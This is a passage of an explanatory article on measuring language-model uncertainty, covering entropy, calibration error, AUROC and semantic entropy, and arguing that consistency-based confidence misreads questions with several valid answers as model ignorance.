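# Measuring a language model's uncertainty when a question has several valid free-form answers

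## How a language model's uncertainty is measured

Uncertainty quantification for language models assigns a number to a model's answer, or to the question itself, to indicate how far a reader should trust the answer. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers can seldom spot an error from the text alone. Most research on the problem uses question answering, where experimenters can check the results, and most of it concentrates on questions with one correct answer. Many ordinary questions have more than one, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, which has dozens. A model may give a different correct answer on every run, and several common measures count that variation as uncertainty.

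### From tokens to an output distribution

A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the question and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the pick is a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

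$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A ten-token answer with probability 0.9 for each token has probability 0.35, although each of its tokens was much more likely than any alternative. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) warn in *U-Space* against reading the probability of a sequence as the reliability of an answer, because that probability depends on the answer's length and wording. A common correction for length, which does not address wording, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Converted back to probabilities, these averages are 0.71 for the short answer and 0.90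 for the long one.

The software can draw each token at random in proportion to its probability instead of always picking the most likely one, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. Repeated sampling estimates the output distribution, which is the probability that the model gives each possible answer to a question. If ten runs of "What is the capital of Australia?" yield Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, the estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

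Ten samples give a coarse estimate, and generating them takes a lot of computation with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared only the final answers, but each sample still required a full run of working, with a limit of 60,000 tokens.

### Entropy and confidence

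Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. For answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms the Australian example gives 0.80. Had all ten samples agreed, the entropy would be 0, and three equally frequent answers would give log 3, or 1.10. Nobody can list every string a model might write, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the usual recipe: draw some answers, take the length-corrected log-probability of each, and average these with the sign reversed. (With the length correction, the result is strictly speaking no longer the entropy of the output distribution.)

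Entropy belongs to a question. Confidence belongs to a particular answer: it is a number from 0 to 1 meant to say how likely that answer is to be correct. A simple version takes the most common answer $\hat{a}$ among $K$ samples $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ and uses its share of them:

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the samples match and 0 otherwise, so Canberra gets a confidence of 0.7. The idea is to treat the model's probability of generating an answer as its confidence in that answer (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*). But how often a model writes "Canberra" can differ from how likely "Canberra" is to be right, and only a test against marked answers can show by how much.

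### Calibration and ranking

Such a test requires judging whether each answer is correct. Usually a person, a string comparison or another language model checks the answer against a reference answer recorded in a dataset. These reference answers can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 100 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, by hand and found five whose reference answers left out acceptable ones.

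A measure has good calibration if answers given with confidence $c$ are correct in a share $c$ of cases:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, then, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average departure from this ideal. The experimenter sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gaps by the number of answers in the bin:

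$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5. If four of the first five and two of the second five are correct, accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.4 in the second. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1.

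ECE depends on the number of bins and on which questions are pooled. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two versions of a model have accuracies of 50% and 70%. A constant confidence of 60% has an ECE of 0.1 on each version separately but 0 on the pooled answers, because one version's overconfidence cancels the other's underconfidence.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

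$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. The ten answers above contain six correct and four incorrect ones, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 pairs the correct answer has the higher confidence, 10 are ties and 2 are the wrong way round, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

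Different confidence scores for these ten answers show how much the two properties can differ. The ECE figures use ten equal-width bins.

| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.5 for the other five | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for each correct answer, 0.98 for each incorrect one | 0.39 | 1 |

Giving every answer a score of 0.6 matches the overall accuracy exactly but doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. The scores of 0.99 and 0.98 make no sense as probabilities, even though they separate good answers from bad ones perfectly.

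Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions and found little correlation between ECE and AUROC, in some cases almost none. ECE measures calibration, and AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The verification method in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) moved all confidence scores toward the model's actual accuracy, which improved ECE but left AUROC flat or slightly lower. Calibration is easier to repair afterwards than discrimination, because a simple rescaling can bring the scores into line with observed accuracy. But *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve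 discrimination.

### Families of measures and their uses

Measures of uncertainty differ mainly in what they require from the model. Token-probability measures use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so they need only one run, but the model's owner has to disclose those probabilities. Consistency-based measures sample several answers and treat agreement among them as confidence. They can work from text alone, but each sample requires a separate run.

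To get a model's stated confidence, the experimenter prompts it to add a figure to its answer, such as 85 out of 100. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe such figures as typically high, round and overconfident. A model can also judge its own answer. The experimenter shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

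Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce each token. Probes need little compute to run, but they require access to the model's internals and usually a set of answers already marked as correct or incorrect. Ensembles use several models, or several variants of one, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Training many large models is impractical, so the variants often share one model and differ only in small add-on modules.

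Kang and colleagues compared measures on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, a trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, one of the agreement measures 0.81, stated confidence 0.76 and self-judgement 0.73. With GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence reached 0.84, above the same agreement measure at 0.82. How the families of measures rank depends on the model and the task.

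People use these scores to decide what a system should do with a question. When confidence falls below a threshold, the system can decline to answer, flag the answer for human review, look something up, call a tool such as a calculator, or spend more reasoning on the question. An operator who sends the least certain tenth of all answers to a reviewer only needs scores that rank the answers well. A rule like "answer only if the chance of being right is above 80%" also needs the scores to be calibrated.

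### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model doesn't know, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the true answers. More knowledge can reduce only the first kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data lets a model predict its flips correctly more than half the time on average. In language, Kang and colleagues count questions with several equally valid responses as a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

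A standard formula makes the split precise. Imagine a collection of models with different parameters $\theta$, all plausible in light of the training data, and average their predictions. The entropy of that average has two parts:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ means an average over the models. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual models. The term $I$ is the epistemic part, the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree.

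If two models each give heads and tails a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model instead gives heads a probability of 1 and the other gives tails a probability of 1, their average is still 0.5 each and the total entropy is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. A deployed language model is a single set of parameters, so there are no other models to compare it with. Lin and colleagues note that applying the formula to it naively therefore labels all of its uncertainty aleatoric, including uncertainty that comes from gaps in knowledge.

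The distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and uncertainty due to chance is less clear than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that published definitions contradict each other even in toy cases. If one candidate model is certain that a coin will land heads and another is certain of tails, some definitions find maximal epistemic uncertainty because the candidates disagree completely, while others find almost none because only two candidates remain. The distinction also depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the toss better than chance. What had looked like pure chance would then turn out to be missing knowledge. Similarly, a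 vague question can become answerable after one more remark from the person asking.

### Why answers differ when the model is not ignorant

If a model lacks the relevant fact, its sampled answers may vary widely, and it should abstain or look the fact up. Answers can also vary widely for at least three other reasons.

One reason sampled answers differ is wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings but give the same answer. If each made up a third of the samples, the entropy over strings would be 1.10 and the entropy over meanings would be 0. In this case the model should answer, and any of the wordings will do. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy, was designed for this case.

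A question can also have several valid answers that differ in meaning. The dataset in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates this case from gaps in knowledge and ambiguous questions. The paper uses the example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal is correct, and the model can name one with full confidence or offer several. In the idealised case of $N$ equally good answers, each gets probability $1/N$, and the entropy is $\log N$ even if the model has no gap in its knowledge of them.

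The question may instead be ambiguous, leaving open what is being asked. A model can give a different year each time it is asked "When was that building constructed?" because it may answer about a different building each time. Here the model should ask which building the person means, since the reply would narrow the answers. The desert question needs no clarification because any correct answer, such as a camel, will satisfy the person.

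Grouping by meaning does not help with the desert question, because a camel and a scorpion are different answers. Suppose a model splits its samples evenly among camel, scorpion, fennec fox and rattlesnake. Agreement is 0.25 and entropy is log 4, or 1.39. A model that guesses evenly among four years for the date of an obscure treaty produces the same two figures, even though only the treaty question calls for looking up the answer.

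## Where the assumption of one correct label enters

Consistency-based measures give the treaty dates and the desert animals the same score because they treat the probability that the model gives an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) state the premise that a model's samples should converge if it knows the answer. This premise depends on the one-correct-label assumption that each question has exactly one correct answer. Without that assumption, how often a model gives an answer is different from how likely that answer is to be correct, and even a perfect model cannot make the two match for every answer.

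### Two probabilities with different totals

Different wordings of the same answer to a question $x$ count as one answer. Each possible answer $y$ has an output probability, $p(y \mid x)$, and a probability of being valid given the available evidence, $v(y \mid x)$. The output probabilities sum to 1 because each run ends in one answer.

If exactly one answer is correct, the answers' probabilities of being correct sum to 1, just as their output frequencies do. A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only one of these cities can be the capital, so the same numbers could also be the chances that each city is right. They would differ from those chances if the model were overconfident.

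Now let $V(x)$ be the set of valid answers, which may have several members. Then

$$\sum_y v(y \mid x) = \sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[y \in V(x)]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[|V(x)|\bigr] = N(x)$$

Each answer adds 1 to the count if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, so the total is the expected number of valid answers, $N(x)$. A question with an even chance of having one valid answer or three has $N(x) = 2$. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019), in *Multilabel reductions*, use the same quantity for multilabel classification, where one item can have several correct labels, such as a photograph that shows several people. Subtracting the output probabilities gives

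$$\sum_y \bigl[v(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x)\bigr] = N(x) - 1$$

If a question has more than one valid answer on average, the output probabilities fall short of the chances of being correct by a total of $N(x) - 1$. More training can move the shortfall from one answer to another but cannot remove it, because the output probabilities can never add up to more than 1. (A question with a false premise may have no valid answer at all. Then $N(x)$ can be below 1 and the mismatch runs the other way.)

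### Four valid answers

Suppose someone asks a model to name one of Jupiter's four largest moons, which are Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. The model always answers correctly and gives each moon in a quarter of its runs, so its confidence in any one answer is 0.25.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that each have four valid answers. It always gives a valid one, and its average confidence is 0.25. An examiner with all four answers marks every response correct, so accuracy is 1, which is 0.75 above confidence. If the examiner has only one reference answer per question, drawn at random from the four, the model matches it about a quarter of the time. Accuracy is then about 0.25 and the model appears perfectly calibrated, but only because the examiner has marked about three quarters of its valid answers wrong.

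A model that names Ganymede every time gets the opposite results:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy, full list | Gap | Accuracy, one random reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names each moon equally often | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always names Ganymede | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both models always answer correctly, but the varied model looks badly underconfident when answers are scored against the full list of valid answers, and the repetitive model looks badly overconfident when they are scored against single references.

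With $N$ valid answers in equal shares, confidence is $1/N$ and the gap against the full list is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

This gap is 0.5 for two valid answers, 0.9 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. It is the largest possible gap for a model that gives only valid answers and whose confidence is the share of its most common answer, because the largest of $N$ shares is at least $1/N$. If the model named Ganymede in 70% of runs and each of the other three moons in 10%, the gap would be 0.3.

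How far a model's measured confidence falls below its chance of being right therefore depends on how widely it spreads its answers, and some models hardly spread them. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but when Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models for one ten times, the models gave only Euclid's. A measure that compared proof strategies would give those answers a confidence of 1, despite the many valid alternatives.

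### Which probability the scoring rules reward

Researchers often train or evaluate probabilities with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. For a single answer with confidence $c$ and a label $\ell$ of 1 or 0, the two most common rules are

$$\text{Brier score} = (c - \ell)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\ell \log c - (1-\ell)\log(1-c)$$

Both are strictly proper, which means the average penalty is lowest when, and only when, the stated probability equals the true one. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the expected Brier score for a whole distribution as $\sum_i q_i^2 - (p_i - q_i)^2$, where $q$ is the true distribution and $p$ is the stated one. The sign is flipped so that higher is better. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when $p = q$.

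The true probability in question is the probability of whatever the label records. If the label records whether the answer matches one sampled reference, the best confidence is the frequency with which that answer turns up as a reference. This frequency belongs to the true answer distribution, $p^*$, which describes how often each valid answer occurs in the world or in a chosen body of text. If the label instead records a judgement of validity, the best confidence is the probability of being correct, $v$. For the answer "Ganymede", with all four moons equally common as references, the average penalties are:

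| What the label records | Brier, $c = 0.25$ | Brier, $c = 1$ | Log loss, $c = 0.25$ | Log loss, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with one random reference | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.56 | infinite |
| Validity | 0.56 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

A confidence of 0.25 is the best possible report under the first kind of label and a poor one under the second. This holds for both log loss and the Brier score, since both have the same optimum once the label is fixed.

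Menon and colleagues prove the general version for strictly proper losses. With ideal training, a classifier that scores each label separately outputs $v$, while one that turns every correct label into its own single-label training example outputs $v/N(x)$. In their extreme case, all $L$ labels certainly apply to an item. Separate scoring gives each label a 1, while the single-label method gives each $1/L$, which is easy to misread as low relevance. The scores differ by $1 - 1/L$, which is the earlier $1 - 1/N$ gap with $N = L$.

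Dividing by $N(x)$ doesn't change how the answers to one question rank against each other, but it can misrank answers to different questions. Ganymede, which is certainly correct, gets a confidence of 0.25 and ranks below an answer with a 40% chance of being right on a question with only one valid answer. The division can also lower AUROC, which usually compares answers to different questions. Multiplying each confidence by $N(x)$ would correct this if we knew how many valid answers each question had.

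The order can change even within one question when the number of valid labels is uncertain. Some popular text-classification tools, including fastText, train on an item with several labels by picking one at random. *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018) proves that this shortcut can put the wrong label first. The paper's counterexample uses three abstract labels, but its probabilities also fit a blurred photograph. The photograph has a 10% chance of showing an adult dog, for which only "dog" is correct, a 50% chance of showing a puppy, for which both "dog" and "puppy" are correct, and a 40% chance of showing a wolf.

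| Label | Probability of being correct | Probability after picking one label at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Puppy | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Wolf | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The classifier splits probability between "dog" and "puppy", which puts "dog" below "wolf", so its first choice is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. The true probabilities sum to 1.5, which is the expected number of correct labels. The classifier still ranks the labels in the right order if they are independent of each other.

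A language model's basic training uses sampled-reference labels. The training text contains one next token at each position, and log loss penalises the model for giving that token a low probability, even where a different token would have been just as good. Ideal training would therefore make the model reproduce the frequencies in its training text. If a quarter of the relevant passages name Ganymede, an ideally trained model would give it a probability of 0.25, which would not indicate any doubt about whether Ganymede is a large moon of Jupiter.

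### From classifiers to language models

The assumption of one correct label comes from classification tasks where it was true or nearly true. A conventional classifier assigns each item to one of $K$ categories, and its last step turns $K$ scores into probabilities that sum to 1. This suits handwritten digits because a 3 cannot also be an 8. Expected calibration error was introduced in 2015 for two-category problems, and Guo and colleagues extended it to many categories in 2017 by comparing the highest probability with the accuracy of the top prediction. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this definition implicitly assumes one true class for each item.

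Multiple-choice exams brought the same set-up to language models, and there the assumption usually holds. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) relies on it to test six open models on questions from MMLU, a large exam benchmark with four options per question. Each model was asked for its confidence in each option separately. Since exactly one option is correct, the four figures should total 100%, and any excess is an inconsistency that can be detected without an answer key. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, and from about 198% to 315% when it presented the answer as the model's own.

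The same check would fail on the moon question. A perfectly calibrated model should output 100% for each of the four moons, a total of 400%. Scaling the figures down so that they total 100% would create the underconfidence that the derivation predicts.

### Early objections from annotation and translation

Researchers working with human annotators ran into the problem before chatbots were common. In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Careful annotators often disagree, and some of this disagreement, called human label variation, remains no matter how many annotators a project hires.

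Baan and colleagues imagined an oracle that predicts the exact share of annotators who choose each label. If 60 of 100 people choose "implies", the oracle gives that label 0.6. The usual marking counts the majority label as correct, so the oracle's top prediction is always right, but its confidence is below 1 whenever annotators disagree. They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, with 100 votes per pair. On one part of the dataset, the oracle had an accuracy of 1.00 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, had an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than the oracle.

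They proposed comparing the two distributions item by item instead:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|f_k(x) - \pi_k(x)\bigr|$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's probability for label $k$ and $\pi_k$ the share of annotators who chose it. The oracle scores 0. The comparison also exposed a weakness in temperature scaling, a standard repair that makes all of a classifier's probabilities flatter or sharper by the same rule. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer individual items matched the votes closely than before.

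A vote share is not a probability of being correct. If 30% of annotators choose "contradicts", we cannot tell from the figure alone whether they found a legitimate reading or misread the sentence. The moons example avoids this doubt because people who name different moons would accept each other's answers. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish two meanings that researchers give to the same number: the chance that a prediction is right, and the share of people who would give that label. A common explanation of calibration, that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, fits both because "event" can mean either. They argue that one distribution cannot represent both. Ordinary training on single annotations does not reward a model for representing uncertainty about its own correctness, so they would use the output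 distribution for human variation and predict errors another way, such as with a separate module. This is hard to put into practice because most datasets record one annotation per item and nobody knows how many would be enough.

Translation is closer to free-form question answering, because one sentence can have many correct translations. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, collected ten extra human translations for each of 500 English sentences. They scored an English-to-French system with BLEU, which measures word and phrase overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The system's average sentence score was 41.4 against the single reference in the original dataset, and 70.2 when each translation was compared with the closest of the ten new references. One valid translation scored badly because it used a synonym for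 "election" with a different grammatical gender, which changed the endings of the words that followed.

The paper also describes a real system that, like the hypothetical model, looks calibrated against random references. For each sentence, Ott and colleagues added up the probabilities of the system's top 200 translations, which totaled 22.4% on average. The human reference appeared among those 200 at about the same rate, so the system was well calibrated against sampled references even though it gave most individual translations a tiny probability. One English sentence about a president cutting off a speaker occurred almost 800 times in the training data with 36 different translations, and the system's probabilities followed their frequencies fairly well.

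Not all of the system's variety was legitimate, though. Two human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, against 28.6 for two random samples from the system, so the system spread its probability more widely than human translators do. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs had a "translation" that was mostly a copy of the source sentence, and the system learned to reproduce this error. Matching the frequencies in a body of text guarantees valid answers only if every answer in the text is valid. Much of the variety in translation is also in wording rather than meaning. Later measures handle this by computing calibration over meaning classes, which are groups of answers with the same meaning.

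### The case for a single reference

Despite these objections, single references are still used in testing, for good reasons. A program can compare two strings with very little computation and get the same result every time. Complete lists of valid answers take a lot of work to compile, and for some requests they are impossible. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish questions with a finite set of valid answers from requests such as "write a poem about AI", where the set is infinite and an examiner can at best sort the answers into types.

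The alternative is to let a person or another language model judge each answer, and judges make mistakes. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, work out what those mistakes cost. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the correctness labels is wrong at random, and correct and incorrect answers are equally common, a true AUROC of $A$ shifts toward 0.5 by about

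$$\varepsilon\,|2A - 1|$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect measure scores 0.90 on average. A measure that would score 0.90 with correct labels drops to 0.82, and one that would score 0.80 drops to 0.74, so noise also shrinks the differences between good measures that a benchmark is supposed to detect. Mistakes in the worst possible places could shift the score by up to $2\varepsilon$, here 0.20.

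The SALT benchmark avoids using judges. A program generates the tasks, and each has one long answer that the program can compute in advance. The six tasks in the main analysis are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products (another matrix operation), predicting the output of code, deducing truth values from logical formulas, writing out the complement of a DNA sequence, and listing all words of a given kind in a passage. The benchmark checks each small unit of the answer, such as one entry of a matrix, for an exact match. Models cannot have memorised the answers, because the program can always generate new tasks. The tasks are also not trivial. Across more than 50 models, the average precision on DNA complements was only 37.8%, although the rule is just to swap A with T and C with G.

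Marking answers in SALT still involves a choice about how to align them. SALT compares units by position, so one missing entry can make all the later ones count as wrong. When Amit and colleagues used a program to realign the sequences first, measured precision rose on every task. They kept the strict version because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error. Results from SALT only partly carry over to other tests. Its ranking of confidence measures agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition with one numerical answer per problem, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

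The argument from label noise supports deterministic answers only for tasks that have one. On the moon question, scoring against a single random reference mislabels three quarters of the valid answers, far more than the 10% in the example. All of these errors mark correct answers as incorrect, and they affect varied and repetitive models alike but make only the repetitive ones look overconfident. A benchmark like SALT can show which measures detect miscalculated matrix entries, but not which ones treat a choice among valid answers as ignorance, because each of its tasks has only one valid answer.

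## Grouping answers by meaning before measuring entropy

A model can word the same answer in different ways, so its sampled answers can differ even when a question has only one correct answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. It names the right city nine times out of ten, but none of its strings has a probability above 0.5. Semantic entropy corrects for this by adding the probabilities of all wordings of an answer before measuring how widely probability is spread across the answers.

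### How rewordings split probability

The problem first drew attention in multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, by comparing the probabilities they gave to the listed options. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but the model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving little for a rare phrase like "whirlpool bath".

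Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition, because strings that express the same concept compete for a fixed total probability. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

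In COPA, a test of cause and effect, $x$ might be "The bar closed because" and $x_{\text{domain}}$ would be just "because". A rare wording has a low probability after both prompts, so the division cancels much of the penalty for rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on COPA from 85.2% to 89.2%.

To check whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions so that the model scored the same string for both options. For example, they compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" with its probability after "It was crowded so". They concluded that competition was the main reason raw probability had done badly, but their results only partly support this. Across eight model sizes, the reversal raised the accuracy of raw probability in four cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, including the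 largest GPT-3. The reversed sentences may also read less naturally, which could hide some of the gain.

In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less likely. In the reversed version, the log-probability stayed at about −12.

A reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each option $\ell$ in the list $\mathcal{L}$, let $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ be the set of all strings that mean the same as $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. Then

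$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \bigl(P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr)$$

With the options "Paris" and "London" and the probabilities from the French example, the total is 0.4, all from "It's Paris". The reply also shows that competition cannot change the model's choice when the gap between the top two options is larger than the total probability of the strings outside the list. For example, if the only two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, the strings outside the list share the remaining 0.30. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, it would not close the gap of 0.50.

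Splitting probability between phrasings of the same answer distorts measures of uncertainty. Using the sequence probability of "Paris" as the model's confidence gives 0.5, although the model names the city with probability 0.9 across all phrasings. The split doesn't harm the answer itself when the model answers freely instead of choosing from a list, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both fine.

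Correcting for length does not help. If "It's Paris" has two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 1, its length-corrected probability is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, while one-token "Paris" stays at 0.5. Neither figure is close to 0.9, the combined probability of the two phrasings, and their sum is 1.13, which is too high to be a probability. Entropy over strings still treats the two phrasings as different answers, so it counts three answers instead of two.

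### From sampled answers to meaning classes

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a language model's answers over different meanings. The method requires sampling answers from the language model and comparing them with a second model, but the language model needs no extra training.

The software first draws $M$ answers to the same question, usually about ten, then decides which of them mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used entailment to decide this. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris" but says more than "Paris".

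The program attaches the question to both answers before passing them to the comparison model. The word "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on natural language inference, the same sentence-pair task that human annotators did for ChaosNLI. The program runs each pair through the model in both directions and treats the answers as equivalent only if both results are "entailment".

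The grouping goes through the answers in order:

1. The first answer starts a meaning class.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing class.
3. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that class. If it matches no class, it starts a new one.
4. The program repeats this until it has placed every answer.

Comparing an answer with one member of each class is enough because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, or at most 17 if they fall into two classes. Each comparison takes less compute than generating a single token with the large language model, so drawing the samples takes nearly all the compute. The comparison model makes mistakes, and for some pairs, such as a full date and the year alone, it is unclear whether the two answers mean the same thing.

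The last step adds the probabilities within each class $c$ and takes the entropy over classes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

where $s$ is a single string. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with the capital of France. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one class with probability 0.9, and "London" forms another with 0.1. The entropy over meanings is therefore

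$$-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 = 0.33$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the second answer is "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", no two answers share a meaning and grouping changes nothing.

| Answers and probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

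Entropy over strings cannot tell a model that varies its phrasing from one that wavers between Paris and Rome. A standard identity shows exactly what grouping removes:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, H(\text{strings} \mid c)$$

The last term is the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. In the first row of the table, it is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618, and adding 0.325 gives the entropy over strings, 0.94. Because this term is never negative, semantic entropy with correct grouping cannot exceed the entropy over strings, and any difference between them comes only from wording. Semantic entropy still includes any spread over meanings, even when several of those meanings are correct answers.

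### Estimating the entropy from a few samples

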